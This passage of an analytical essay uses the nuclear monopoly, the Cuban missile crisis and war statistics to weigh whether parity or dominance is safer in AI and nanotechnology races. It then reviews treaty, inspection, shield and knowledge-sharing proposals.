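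Some of the boldest official statements about attacking the Soviet Union came after its first nuclear test, in August 1949. A year later the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel the Soviet Union to cooperate for peace, and the administration disowned his remarks. Within days the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had said that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. The United States had 299 bombs in 1950, by its official count, and the Soviet Union had about five, according to CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The timing fits the commitment problem, in which the pressure to attack is strongest when a lead is visibly shrinking.

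Truman's government had both moral and practical reasons to refuse. NSC 68, the strategy paper his officials wrote in early 1950, argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and probably would not force the Soviet government to surrender. An attack would also have exposed America's European allies to the Soviet army.

Because all these reasons weighed against attacking, Truman's restraint is weak evidence about what a state with a decisive advantage would do. His advisers expected years of fighting, so he had reason to hold back even without moral scruples. Eisenhower's choice in 1953 is a slightly better test. The United States had about ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and he worried about the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely, but he still decided against attacking. By then, however, Soviet bombers could have destroyed several European capitals.

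The American government rearmed instead. NSC 68 warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years. Its main author, Paul Nitze, thought the prospect of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. The defence budget tripled between 1950 and 1953, once the Korean War had made such spending politically possible. Powell's worked example of a declining state omits the possibility that a leader that is losing its advantage can rearm to try to restore it. Rearming may delay the point at which attacking looks necessary, but it also gives the rival more to fear.

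### What spies could steal

The monopoly would probably have lasted longer without espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied it closely. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Another eighteen months would have extended the monopoly into early 1951, when the United States had about 300 bombs.

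Fuchs could not supply plutonium, though. The test came twenty months later than the Soviet government had planned, and the country did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949 or for a third until late December.

The Americans also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. According to Holloway, the Soviet test came several years before the CIA thought one likely. A leading power tempted to exploit its advantage before it ends may not know when that will be. In this case the mistake may have helped to keep the peace, since a government that thinks it has years left can postpone the hard decision of whether to act.

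### The long road to parity

The table combines American figures from the 1993 release and the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) with outside estimates of the Soviet arsenal. The Soviet figures after 1965 come from *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country* and are rough.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimated) | American warheads for each Soviet one |
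|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 10 |
| 1956 | 3,692 | 426 | 9 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 1,060 | 12 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 8 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 | 5 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | 2.2 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 | 1.4 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 30,062 | 0.8 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 39,197 | 0.6 |

The Soviet Union caught up in technology long before it caught up in numbers. It tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and a full hydrogen bomb three years after, in November 1955. Meanwhile, its arsenal fell further behind. In 1956 it had about as many warheads as the United States had in 1951, and in 1961 it had about as many as the United States had in 1955.

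Both build-ups were very fast by the standards of ordinary arms races. The American stockpile doubled about every 20 months from 1949 to 1961, and the Soviet one about every 15 months from 1950 to 1962. This is close to the pace Binder calculates for robot factories, so the nuclear record may be a fair guide to a race between automated economies. It is a much poorer guide to Gubrud's assemblers, which would double some 40,000 times faster than the Soviet stockpile did.

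A large lead in nuclear weapons did not give the United States much freedom of action. In late 1950 China sent its army against American troops in Korea, although it had no nuclear weapons and its Soviet ally had about five. Some Chinese leaders had argued against fighting because they feared the bomb, while others thought the Soviet alliance would deter the Americans from using it. American officials studied atomic attacks several times and found few good targets in Korea. Bombing bases or cities in China would have widened a war they wanted to contain, and their allies strongly objected. Eisenhower later claimed that nuclear threats had brought about the armistice of July 1953, but Holloway reports evidence from Russian archives that the main cause was Stalin's death that March.

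### When did leaders accept that they were vulnerable?

The hydrogen bomb frightened political leaders well before the arsenals were equal. Churchill wrote to Eisenhower in 1954 that four or five of the new bombs would kill several million people in London. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, Eisenhower told the Soviet leaders that a major war would destroy the Northern Hemisphere. Khrushchev recalled coming home encouraged, having realised that his enemies probably feared him as much as he feared them. Holloway concludes that by the mid-1950s each nuclear government knew that nuclear war was unacceptable and that the others knew it too. The United States then had about twelve times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so mutual fear did not require equality.

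Military plans did not reflect this understanding. Gubrud points out that American forces remained ready to strike first even after the Soviet Union could retaliate. A president can dread nuclear war and still want to destroy as many enemy bombers as possible on the ground if he thinks war has become unavoidable. The danger was that in a crisis each side might conclude that the other already thought so.

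Even later, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union fully accepted that mutual vulnerability was permanent. They agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, but both kept looking for ways to escape that vulnerability. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) dates the American strategy of "assured destruction", which relied on the ability to retaliate, to 1964–1973. Two further strategies followed, and Njolstad describes the whole period as a continuous search for superiority.

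### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba. Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba's communist government, and historians disagree about how much he also wanted to reduce the American nuclear lead. He had reason to, since the Soviet Union had only about 42 missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory (Norris 2012, *The Cuban Missile Crisis*). The shipment to Cuba included 36 warheads for medium-range missiles that could hit Washington or Dallas. These would have nearly doubled the number of Soviet missile warheads able to reach American cities.

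| October and November 1962 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Total warheads | about 25,500 | about 3,350 |
| Warheads ready for use at the peak of the crisis | about 3,500 | 300 to 500 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 182 | about 42 |

Kristensen and Norris report in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that 158 Soviet warheads were already in Cuba by the time of the American naval blockade. Nearly 100 of them were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have fired at an invading army. The Americans did not know about these, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, did not believe that any warheads for the Soviet missiles had arrived. His generals had plans to invade on 28 October if Khrushchev did not back down.

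Gubrud wrote that the Soviet commander had standing orders to answer an invasion with these weapons. According to Norris, Moscow at first allowed the commander to use them if the Americans landed and he lost contact with his superiors, but Khrushchev withdrew that permission after Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October. Historians still disagree about exactly what the commander could do. Gubrud's version looks overstated, but troops facing defeat might have fired the weapons without permission.

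Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. He had at least seven times as many warheads ready to use as Khrushchev, but even a few Soviet warheads could have killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. The crisis resembles the case in *Safety Not Guaranteed* in which a capable, hostile laggard gambles with an unsafe technology, except that the Soviet Union gambled with missiles.

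### Were the years of transition the most dangerous?

Gubrud sees the thirteen years from the first Soviet nuclear test to the Cuban missile crisis as a warning about how new technology affects rivals. He thinks the worst danger came from intercontinental missiles, which gave only a few minutes' notice of an attack.

The most famous crises of the Cold War fall mainly in those years, but there are too few to prove much. Suppose we count five grave crises: Korea, Berlin in 1961 and Cuba before the end of 1962, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the nuclear scare of 1983 afterwards. If five crises fell at random over the forty years from 1949 to 1989, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least three came in the first thirteen years.

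Norris takes nearly the opposite view from Gubrud. He thinks it helped in 1962 that both arsenals were still fairly immature. He thinks the later years of rough parity were more dangerous, because each side's forces responded so closely to the other's that one alert could have set off a chain of others. In September 1983, for example, Soviet satellites mistakenly reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm.

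Both men could be partly right, because total risk depends on both how often crises happen and how dangerous each one is. For example, three crises with a 5 per cent chance each of nuclear war create a total chance of about 14 per cent, while two crises with a 10 per cent chance each create a total chance of 19 per cent. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but a period with fewer crises can be more dangerous overall.

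Gubrud offered the Cuban missile crisis as a warning about confrontation between rough equals, but the Americans had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviets at the time, so it is better evidence about a laggard trying to catch up. Relations became calmer in the mid-1960s, when the Americans still had about five times as many warheads, but by then both sides were acquiring missiles in submarines and underground silos that could survive an attack. Having forces that could survive seems to have mattered more than having equal numbers, although leaders had also learned from the crisis and quietly accepted the division of Germany.

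### Do equal states fight more often?

Statisticians of war usually study *pair-years*, each being one pair of states in one year. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) covered all pairs from 1816 to 1965, about 200,000 pair-years, and war broke out in fewer than 100 of them, or less than 1 in 2,000. Bremer found that war was less likely when one state had more than ten times the other's strength, even after allowing for shared borders, alliances, wealth, democracy and great-power status. But overwhelming superiority ranked only fifth in importance among these six conditions, while whether the two states were neighbours ranked first.

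Later work suggests why equality might be dangerous. In *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (1996), Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner examined contests for leadership among the great powers and among South American states. They found that war was more likely when a challenger had roughly matched the leading state and was arming unusually fast. They took this fast arming as a sign that the challenger wanted to change the existing order. William Reed's *Information, Power, and War* (2003) links the danger to uncertainty. When two states are close in strength, it is hardest for each to judge what terms the other would accept to avoid fighting, and Reed found more armed conflict near parity.

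On this evidence, a stable lopsided balance looks safer than a stable equal one. But many very unequal pairs, such as the United States and Costa Rica, have little to fight about. These studies also generally measure strength with an index of army size, military spending, population, city population, steel production and energy use. The index does not count nuclear warheads, so it would barely have reflected the American nuclear monopoly. A country with the first working assembler would also score no higher until its factories had already had large effects on the world.

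### Do arms races lead to war?

Early studies disagreed about whether arms races make war more likely. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers. Of the 28 that took place during an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71. Critics objected that most of his cases came from the two world wars, because he had counted each pair of enemies separately. In 1983 Paul Diehl, using different rules, found that only a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that most wars began without one.

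In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample compared the rival measures and found that disputes between great powers were more likely to become wars if both sides were building up their forces. The connection was strong before 1945 but largely disappeared after. Nuclear weapons are a natural explanation, although the Second World War also changed alliances, borders and the number of great powers.

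All three studies covered only states already in a dispute, so they would miss an arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison dealt with this in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by looking for arms races among long-standing rivals, whether or not a dispute had broken out. They counted an arms race only when both states increased their military spending or their troops by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. Rivals in such races had more disputes and more wars than other rivals.

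This is better evidence that arms races are dangerous, but it does not show that arming causes war, because governments also arm when they expect to fight. The governments in these studies also never had to decide within an afternoon how to respond to an arms race. A force growing at 8 per cent a year takes three years to become 26 per cent larger, whereas factories that double every fifteen minutes would grow that much in five minutes.

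### Do two nuclear arsenals prevent war?

Robert Rauchhaus's *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. He found that war was far less likely when both had them, and more likely when only one did. If this were right, it would be strong evidence that symmetric rivalry is safer than a monopoly.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller disputed both results in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They pointed out that the earlier work implied two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight. A statistical model can produce such a large figure when one group in it contains no wars. Using methods better suited to very rare events, they found that the risk of war did not differ significantly between pairs with two nuclear states and pairs with none. Pairs in which only one state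 had nuclear weapons had more minor clashes, but not significantly more wars. They thought the additional clashes occurred because a state widens its ambitions after it gets nuclear weapons.

The absence of war between nuclear powers can prove little about whether their weapons kept the peace. From 1949 to 2000, pairs of nuclear powers accumulated only about 750 pair-years. By a rough calculation, if such pairs would fight once in 2,000 pair-years without nuclear weapons, there would be about a 69 per cent chance of seeing no war even if the weapons had no effect. For bitter rivals that would fight once in 200 pair-years, the chance would be only about 2 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how likely the nuclear powers would have been to fight without their weapons, which nobody can observe. The record also includes an exception, since India and Pakistan fought at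 Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and the standard scholarly list counts this as a war.

### Does the stronger nuclear power win crises?

Even if two nuclear states avoid war, the one with more warheads might get its way. Matthew Kroenig tested this in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. The crises included 26 confrontations, and he counted each one once from each side, for 52 observations. States with more warheads achieved their goals more than half the time, and states with fewer did so less than a fifth of the time.

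Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a very different conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same issue of the journal. They studied 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another give something up or change its behaviour. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and threats by other states about 32 per cent.

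The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig asked which side prevailed in crises between two nuclear states. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether nuclear weapons help a state win concessions from opponents with or without nuclear weapons. The second result fits Stalin's behaviour during the monopoly, when the bomb helped the Americans protect Western Europe but not win concessions. Nuclear states may also make harder demands, which would lower their success rate.

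Kroenig's sample is so small that reclassifying one confrontation would change the success rate by about four percentage points. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, is hard to classify as an American victory because the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, but Kennedy also gave up missiles in Turkey and promised not to invade Cuba.

### Few cases and chosen rivals

The world's nuclear arsenals provide few independent tests of whether parity is safer than dominance. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union, with its successor Russia, built about 97 per cent of the 125,000 nuclear warheads made since 1945. Large nuclear arms races therefore amount to essentially one case. Adding thousands of pair-years of peace between countries that never considered fighting does not make up for the lack of other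 cases.

Governments also choose their rivals and their weapons. Frightened states are more likely to seek the bomb, so they may have more crises than other states for reasons unrelated to the bomb. Researchers can control for borders, alliances and wealth, but not for a government's private conviction that war is coming. *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (Gavin 2019) describes a tension between policymakers, who want lessons from the past, and good historians, who stress uncertainty and the circumstances of each case.

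The most serious limitation of this record may be the slow pace of past changes, which Brundage stressed. Stalin needed four years to build one bomb, and the two superpowers had about six more years before each could destroy the other's main cities with hydrogen bombs.

### Is 2026 like 1945?

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the American lead in AI with the atomic monopoly, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. His main example is Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic gave only to selected organisations after the model found serious flaws in widely used software, one of them 27 years old. Anthropic expected others to match it within six to 18 months. Ferguson, a historian, wrote in June that for at least six months the United States would therefore have a weapon that China lacked.

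He thinks the danger is how this looks to China's leaders. In his account, Truman showed striking restraint while only the United States had the bomb, and today's American leaders show much less. China's leaders might therefore reasonably fear a devastating cyberattack and decide to act first. Their most likely target would be Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist.

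The history of the monopoly gives this fear only limited support. Stalin was much further behind than China is now, and he responded by building his own bomb. Truman also held back partly because his planners did not think they could win quickly. But Stalin had nothing like Taiwan within reach, a single place whose capture would weaken his rival and give him what he most lacked. The case for a Chinese move therefore rests more on the differences between 2026 and 1945 than on the similarities.

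The years around 1960 may be a closer match. The United States and China both have advanced AI and nuclear weapons, but the United States has considerably more of each, much as the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs but far fewer than the Americans. Ferguson compares a possible crisis over Taiwan's chip factories to the one over Cuba. In that comparison, China would be tempted to correct its disadvantage with one bold step, as Khrushchev may have been. The comparison would no longer hold if AI greatly sped up research. If research moved ten times faster, a one-year lead would be worth ten years of progress at the old pace, more than the Americans ever had over the Soviet Union in nuclear technology.

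Ferguson also gives a recent example of military superiority failing to bring obedience. The Pentagon said American forces, using AI to help find targets, struck more than 2,000 sites in Iran in four days, though Ferguson thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated the AI's contribution. Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones, and the United States had not managed to reopen it when he wrote.

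## Can agreements or deliberate restraint make either situation safer?

Equal rivals might agree to limit their weapons before any of them starts a build-up, and a leading power might use its lead to protect its rivals as well as itself. Gubrud and Drexler, who did much to describe the danger, also proposed ways to avoid it. Their proposals depend on governments trusting what they are told about laboratories they cannot easily inspect.

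### Limiting weapons instead of knowledge

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud suggested that states promise not to produce weapons in massive quantities or prepare the facilities to do so. Each state would let its treaty partners keep agreed monitoring equipment on its territory, which he called voluntary transparency. He accepted that a complete ban on using assemblers to make weapons would be easy to dismiss as impractical and impossible to verify. But he thought the worst feature of a build-up would be the mass of weaponry, which is harder to hide than a discovery.

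Under such a treaty, a state could own working assemblers and still comply, so the treaty would protect other states only if they had time to respond to a violation. If the special vats that early assemblers might need took a year to build, inspectors watching for them could give a year's warning. A mature system that used ordinary materials could grow from one gram to one tonne in 20 doublings. That would take five hours at Gubrud's figure of 15 minutes per doubling, 20 days if it doubled daily, and 20 years if it doubled yearly. The treaty could therefore be nearly useless against mature assemblers but quite strong against robot factories.

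Gubrud expected a weak treaty to fail when states most needed it, because even a threat of violence in a serious crisis would probably make them withdraw. If a rival with mature assemblers expelled inspectors, a government with only minutes to avoid being outnumbered might react much as it would if the rival had ordered mobilisation, and start its own build-up without waiting for proof of cheating.

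He therefore wanted monitoring in place while relations were good. This is politically difficult because only people who are anxious about war naturally support arms control, and they are fewest in quiet times. Treder, in the IEET essay, also called for solutions before a build-up began.

### What could inspectors see?

Drexler was more pessimistic about inspection eleven years earlier. *Engines of Creation* gives two reasons why a worldwide ban on molecular manufacturing and AI would probably fail. One is that negotiators could not say where research should stop, because biochemistry leads to assemblers in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI, and each step has medical, military or economic benefits. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are separate from other industries because they require particular isotopes of rare metals.

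The other reason is that reactors and missiles are large, so inspectors can at least limit the size of a hidden nuclear force. Dangerous replicators would be microscopic, and AI software has no physical size. Drexler doubted that anyone could rule out a laboratory being close to a breakthrough.

Gubrud could accept all this and still defend his treaty, because he wanted inspectors to rule out secret arsenals, not secret discoveries. That defence works as long as turning a discovery into an arsenal takes a while. If it takes only a few hours, Drexler's objection applies to arsenals as well as discoveries.

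Inspection would also intrude on private life. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* notes that few people have a private reason to trade in uranium or set off anything resembling a nuclear test, so monitors can look for both without bothering many people. Molecular machines, however, would have many ordinary uses, perhaps in small workshops and homes, and monitors would have to tell harmless processes from dangerous ones at the scale of molecules.

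The institute proposes automatic monitoring that encrypts its observations and reveals them only if they meet criteria agreed beforehand. It borrows Ben Garfinkel's comparison to a dog that reacts to explosives in a suitcase and discloses nothing else about the contents. States might accept such monitors more readily than human inspectors, who could carry away industrial secrets. But the monitors' owners would have to prove that they were not misusing information that nobody else was allowed to see. William Binney, an official at America's National Security Agency, developed a prototype called ThinThread, which would have decrypted information about a person only after a judge found good reason to suspect a serious crime. The agency ended up with a system that lacked those protections.

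In one respect, AI is easier to inspect than Drexler expected. Although a program is intangible, training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph the buildings. Inspectors could count the chips, but would find it harder to tell whether they were serving customers or training a more dangerous model.

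Better algorithms would also make any fixed limit out of date. Suppose a dangerous system needs 10,000 chips today, and that number halves every nine months, as training time has for GPT-2-level models. After three years, the system would need only about 625 chips, and a treaty that covered only sites with thousands of chips would no longer apply to it. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to inspect universities and ordinary businesses.

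Drexler also observed that proper checks would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly and closely. An expert who knows enough to recognise cheating can probably also learn to copy what they see. Two equals might not mind much, since each would learn about as much as it gave away, but a leader would lose part of its lead.

### Orbit, the oceans and Antarctica

Gubrud thought the most important new treaty would ban destructive devices in orbit, including tests of them, and forbid aiming ground-based weapons at objects in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had already banned nuclear weapons from orbit, but not conventional ones. In his account of a crisis, weapons in orbit could strike fastest, so banning them would remove a strong reason to fire first. A ban would also protect the satellites that governments use to monitor one another.

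The ban on ground weapons would be harder to enforce. An interceptor built to hit a missile in space can usually hit a satellite too, so a state could keep these interceptors and call them missile defence.

He also wanted states to settle the ownership of resources in space and the oceans before anyone could exploit them. Nobody has much to lose by sharing something that is still out of reach. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is encouraging. Twelve countries, including both superpowers, set aside their territorial disputes and banned military activity on the continent when nobody could profitably mine it. The treaty has survived, but nobody has yet had machines that would make breaking it worthwhile. A state that expects to be first into space also has a reason to delay talks about sharing.

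Gubrud called on nations to complete nuclear disarmament, but he also thought nuclear weapons might stabilize a confrontation between states with assemblers. Cutting arsenals would reduce the damage from an accidental war now, but it would make it easier for a state that later took the lead to disarm its rivals. He acknowledged this tension and answered that nations must learn to trust one another enough to live without massive arsenals.

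He thought this trust would ultimately require an "integrated international security system". He argued that states with separate armed forces within reach of one another always risk a confrontation, even without ill will. He rejected any world government that could become a tyranny. Nations would instead develop shared laws by agreement and keep their own local laws and customs.

Gubrud did not say who would command this system's forces. If each member country kept its own, the confrontation he feared could break out between members. If they handed their forces to a common command, whoever controlled it would have a decisive advantage, and Caplan's worries about a single government would apply.

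### Keeping rivals equal on purpose

Drexler considered having the democracies and the Soviet bloc develop the new technologies together, sharing tools and information so that neither fell behind. He thought this might be no harder to negotiate than arms control. Arms negotiators try to hinder each other and argue about what words mean, while engineers on a joint project want the same result and can discuss it in mathematics and diagrams. The two superpowers had already flown a joint space mission in the mid-1970s.

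But he did not think equality would be enough. Two gunmen with drawn weapons are equal, yet either can remove the threat from the other by shooting first. A joint project might give both sides fearsome weapons without giving either a defence. He also did not expect a balance to last if the two sides worked separately, since falling a single day behind might be fatal.

To add the missing defence, the Foresight Institute proposes that several powers each run part of a system of active shields, the automatic defences that Drexler wanted to make hard to use for attack. The parts would watch one another as well as everyone else, and if one attacked, the others would combine to stop it. Engineers would publish the rules and test them in simulations, and then all the powers would switch on their shields together. As a precedent for sharing defensive technology, the institute cites America's offer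 to give other nuclear powers, without conditions, its inventions for preventing a rogue launch.

A group of powers can deter an attacker by outnumbering it, but fast production would quickly remove this advantage. Among five equal powers, an attacker faces odds of four to one if the others stay united, compared with even odds against a single rival. If the attacker's machines double every fifteen minutes while the others hesitate, it needs only two doublings, or half an hour, to match the other four combined. Expanding the group to ten powers would extend this to only about 48 minutes. Group deterrence looks far more practical if factories double once a year, because five powers would then have two years to respond.

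The group must also avoid a war while it sets up the shields. One power might finish its designs first and deploy them alone, which gives the others a reason to attack before it can. The institute admits it has "no simple answer" to this danger. The United States and China would also have to give up considerable military power. Any country able to build a shield with strict limits could also build one without those limits, and the institute shares the fear that a shield might be "a permanent military takeover".

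The novelist John Robert Marlow (2004) made a more extreme proposal in *The Superswarm Option*, an appendix to a thriller. He called Drexler's shields "seemingly suicidal" because he thought they would depend on an infallible non-human intelligence. He preferred a swarm of tiny machines spread through the air, sea and rock, with no central command for anyone to seize. Each machine would keep signalling that all was well, and the rest would attack from every side wherever the signals stopped or part of the swarm malfunctioned. Marlow conceded that nothing could stop the swarm if it went wrong on a large scale.

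Marlow overstates his criticism of Drexler, who expected individual AI systems to make mistakes and wanted many different ones to check each other. Marlow also did not discuss how rivals might react to the swarm, which must already be everywhere when a threat appears, including under their cities. A lagging state that found such machines on its territory might take them for the start of a disarming attack, so deploying the swarm without everyone's consent might start the war it was meant to prevent.

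### A leading group of democracies

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed that the democracies work together to stay ahead, build the first assemblers and use their lead time to build active shields.

They would begin by containing the technology. Engineers could limit a replicator to a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. The leading group would then offer the rest of the world limited assemblers that could make houses, cars and computers but no weapons. Researchers who wanted to experiment would get a sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb, with a workspace no wider than a human hair. Any attempt to open it would set off a small charge that destroyed the contents.

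With these things widely available, other countries would have less scientific or economic reason to develop their own assemblers. The group might also destroy the records of how it made its first crude assemblers. Drexler saw these measures as a way to gain time, because he expected people who wanted power to overcome any delay eventually.

The shields would be permanent and would resemble an immune system, with small machines that found and destroyed dangerous replicators. Drexler suggested that if automated engineering worked a million times faster than people, one year's work would produce a million years' worth of designs. With a tenfold speedup, a one-year lead would give only ten years' worth, and he offered no reason to think that would be enough.

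Drexler opposed conquest by the leading group. He called occupying nuclear-armed rivals "hardly a safe policy", and doubted that a conqueror would restrain its own research. He also expected the Soviet Union to discover any large secret programme, and thought it might attack while it still could. So he wanted the institutions that built the shields to be as open as possible, with aims that were hard to change. They could invite Soviet participation, or let foreign inspectors examine key designs, components and stages of production, which can show inspectors what a machine does without teaching them how to make one.

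Two parts of the strategy may conflict. Drexler wanted the democracies to avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory. But he also thought that a leading group with an overwhelming advantage would probably stop its opponents from catching up. The shields would then have to withstand only what somebody could build in secret, not what a rival could build with the resources of half a continent. If a rival built unrestricted assemblers inside its own borders, the leading group would have to invade or accept a threat that the shields might not withstand.

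His example of a shield in space has a related weakness, because a defence that applies the same rule to everyone can still favour the side with other ways to attack. The shield would fire only at massive flights of missiles and could not tell which side had launched them, so it would appear to protect both sides equally. If the leader used tiny machines to disable many of the laggard's missiles on the ground, the shield would not interfere, but it might stop the missiles that the laggard launched in reply.

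### Spending a lead on caution

A leader could also slow down and test its work more carefully. Drexler wanted the democracies to have a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because people who feared losing might panic. Armstrong and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion using a model of a race in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

This kind of restraint has the advantage of needing no treaty. A state that is twelve months ahead can spend six months on tests and still be six months ahead if its rival does not speed up. But the state has to know how large its lead is. American intelligence expected the atomic monopoly to last several years longer than it did, and a government that made the same mistake about AI might pause long enough to lose its lead.

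American limits on chip exports to China could lengthen an American lead without China's consent. Extending a one-year lead to eighteen months would make development safer only if American developers used the extra six months to be careful. Otherwise the United States would reach the same dangers at the same speed, with a more frightened rival behind it. Amodei has called for slower development, which would use the time this way, but neither he nor the other company heads who supported the call can commit the American government to it, let alone China's.

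The rival may also fail to notice the leader's caution, because from outside a paused laboratory looks much like one working in secret. Unless the leader allows some inspection, its pause may reduce the risk of an accident but not the risk of a preventive attack.

### Sharing knowledge with the laggard

A leader might persuade the laggard to stop racing by giving it useful discoveries. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper from 2022, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model two states that choose in each round whether to do research. Research may produce an ordinary but useful discovery, and any discovery might be the decisive one that ends the race. Research can also cause an accident that harms both states.

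Under the proposed deal, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the two states go back to racing permanently. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. The leader is sure to make the decisive discovery first, and accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting.

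Stafford and Trager found that the deal often depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In one example, research lowers a side's payoff by 1 each round and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being decisive. The winner then gains 1 in every later round, while the loser loses 4. Both sides accept the deal only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear and keeps its discoveries to itself.

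The deal can fail if the stakes are too low. When the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1 in this example, the leader refuses to share, whatever the gap. It shares only because it fears losing, so the rival must be close enough to be dangerous. A very distant laggard may accept a deal or give up by itself, but if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, both states will race however far apart they are.

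This gives another reason for caution about export controls. If the controls pushed China far enough behind, the United States might no longer have a reason to offer China anything, while China might still find ordinary AI research profitable enough to continue. We can't use the model to estimate how far behind that is, because nobody has measured the gap between the two countries in the model's units.

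Paying the laggard to stop can fail where sharing knowledge works, though it seems simpler. A paid laggard does no research and receives no knowledge, so it falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it would start racing while it still had a chance, and the leader, expecting that, would stop paying even earlier. In some cases, these expectations prevent the agreement from ever starting. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race, so the leader continues to have a reason to keep its promise.

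The two researchers also tested what happens when one side cannot see whether the other is cheating. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret. It may still choose not to if the decisive discovery is far away, or if accidents are likely or damaging, because an accident would reveal the research. In the other version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the states agree that it will share one every few rounds. This can also work, but the deal may collapse if the leader finds nothing for a long time and runs out of discoveries to share, because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

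Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first wanted only to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Countries without it objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots, and several of them could probably have built one within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and the final treaty included a duty to help with the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not use this help to make weapons. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

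It is uncertain how much of this success came from sharing. The historian Swango denies that the treaty was meant as such a bargain, and American security guarantees gave many allies another reason to go without the bomb. Some studies have found that countries that received help with civilian nuclear technology were more likely to seek weapons, although one of these studies also found that joining the treaty made this less likely.

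The treaty is also an imperfect guide to a contest between two great powers. It required weaker members to give up weapons that both superpowers kept, but it did not require either superpower to let the other win. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard agrees to let the leader win, and it can respond to a broken promise only by racing again. A real laggard could also sabotage the leader's work or start a war, perhaps shortly before the decisive discovery. Sharing therefore looks more useful for reducing accidents than for preventing an attack by a state that fears conquest.

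### Do equals agree more easily?

Two attempts to control nuclear weapons seem to suggest that equals reach agreement more easily. In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines. It would inspect all countries, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working.

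The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and set up controls afterwards, the reverse of Baruch's order, and insisted on keeping its veto. Baruch's plan would have required it to open its territory and halt its own programme while the Americans still had the only bombs. Even after destroying those bombs, the Americans would have known how to build more, and Soviet scientists would not. Drexler's leading group would be making a similar offer, since the followers would have to give up their chance to catch up before they could see whether the leader would keep its word.

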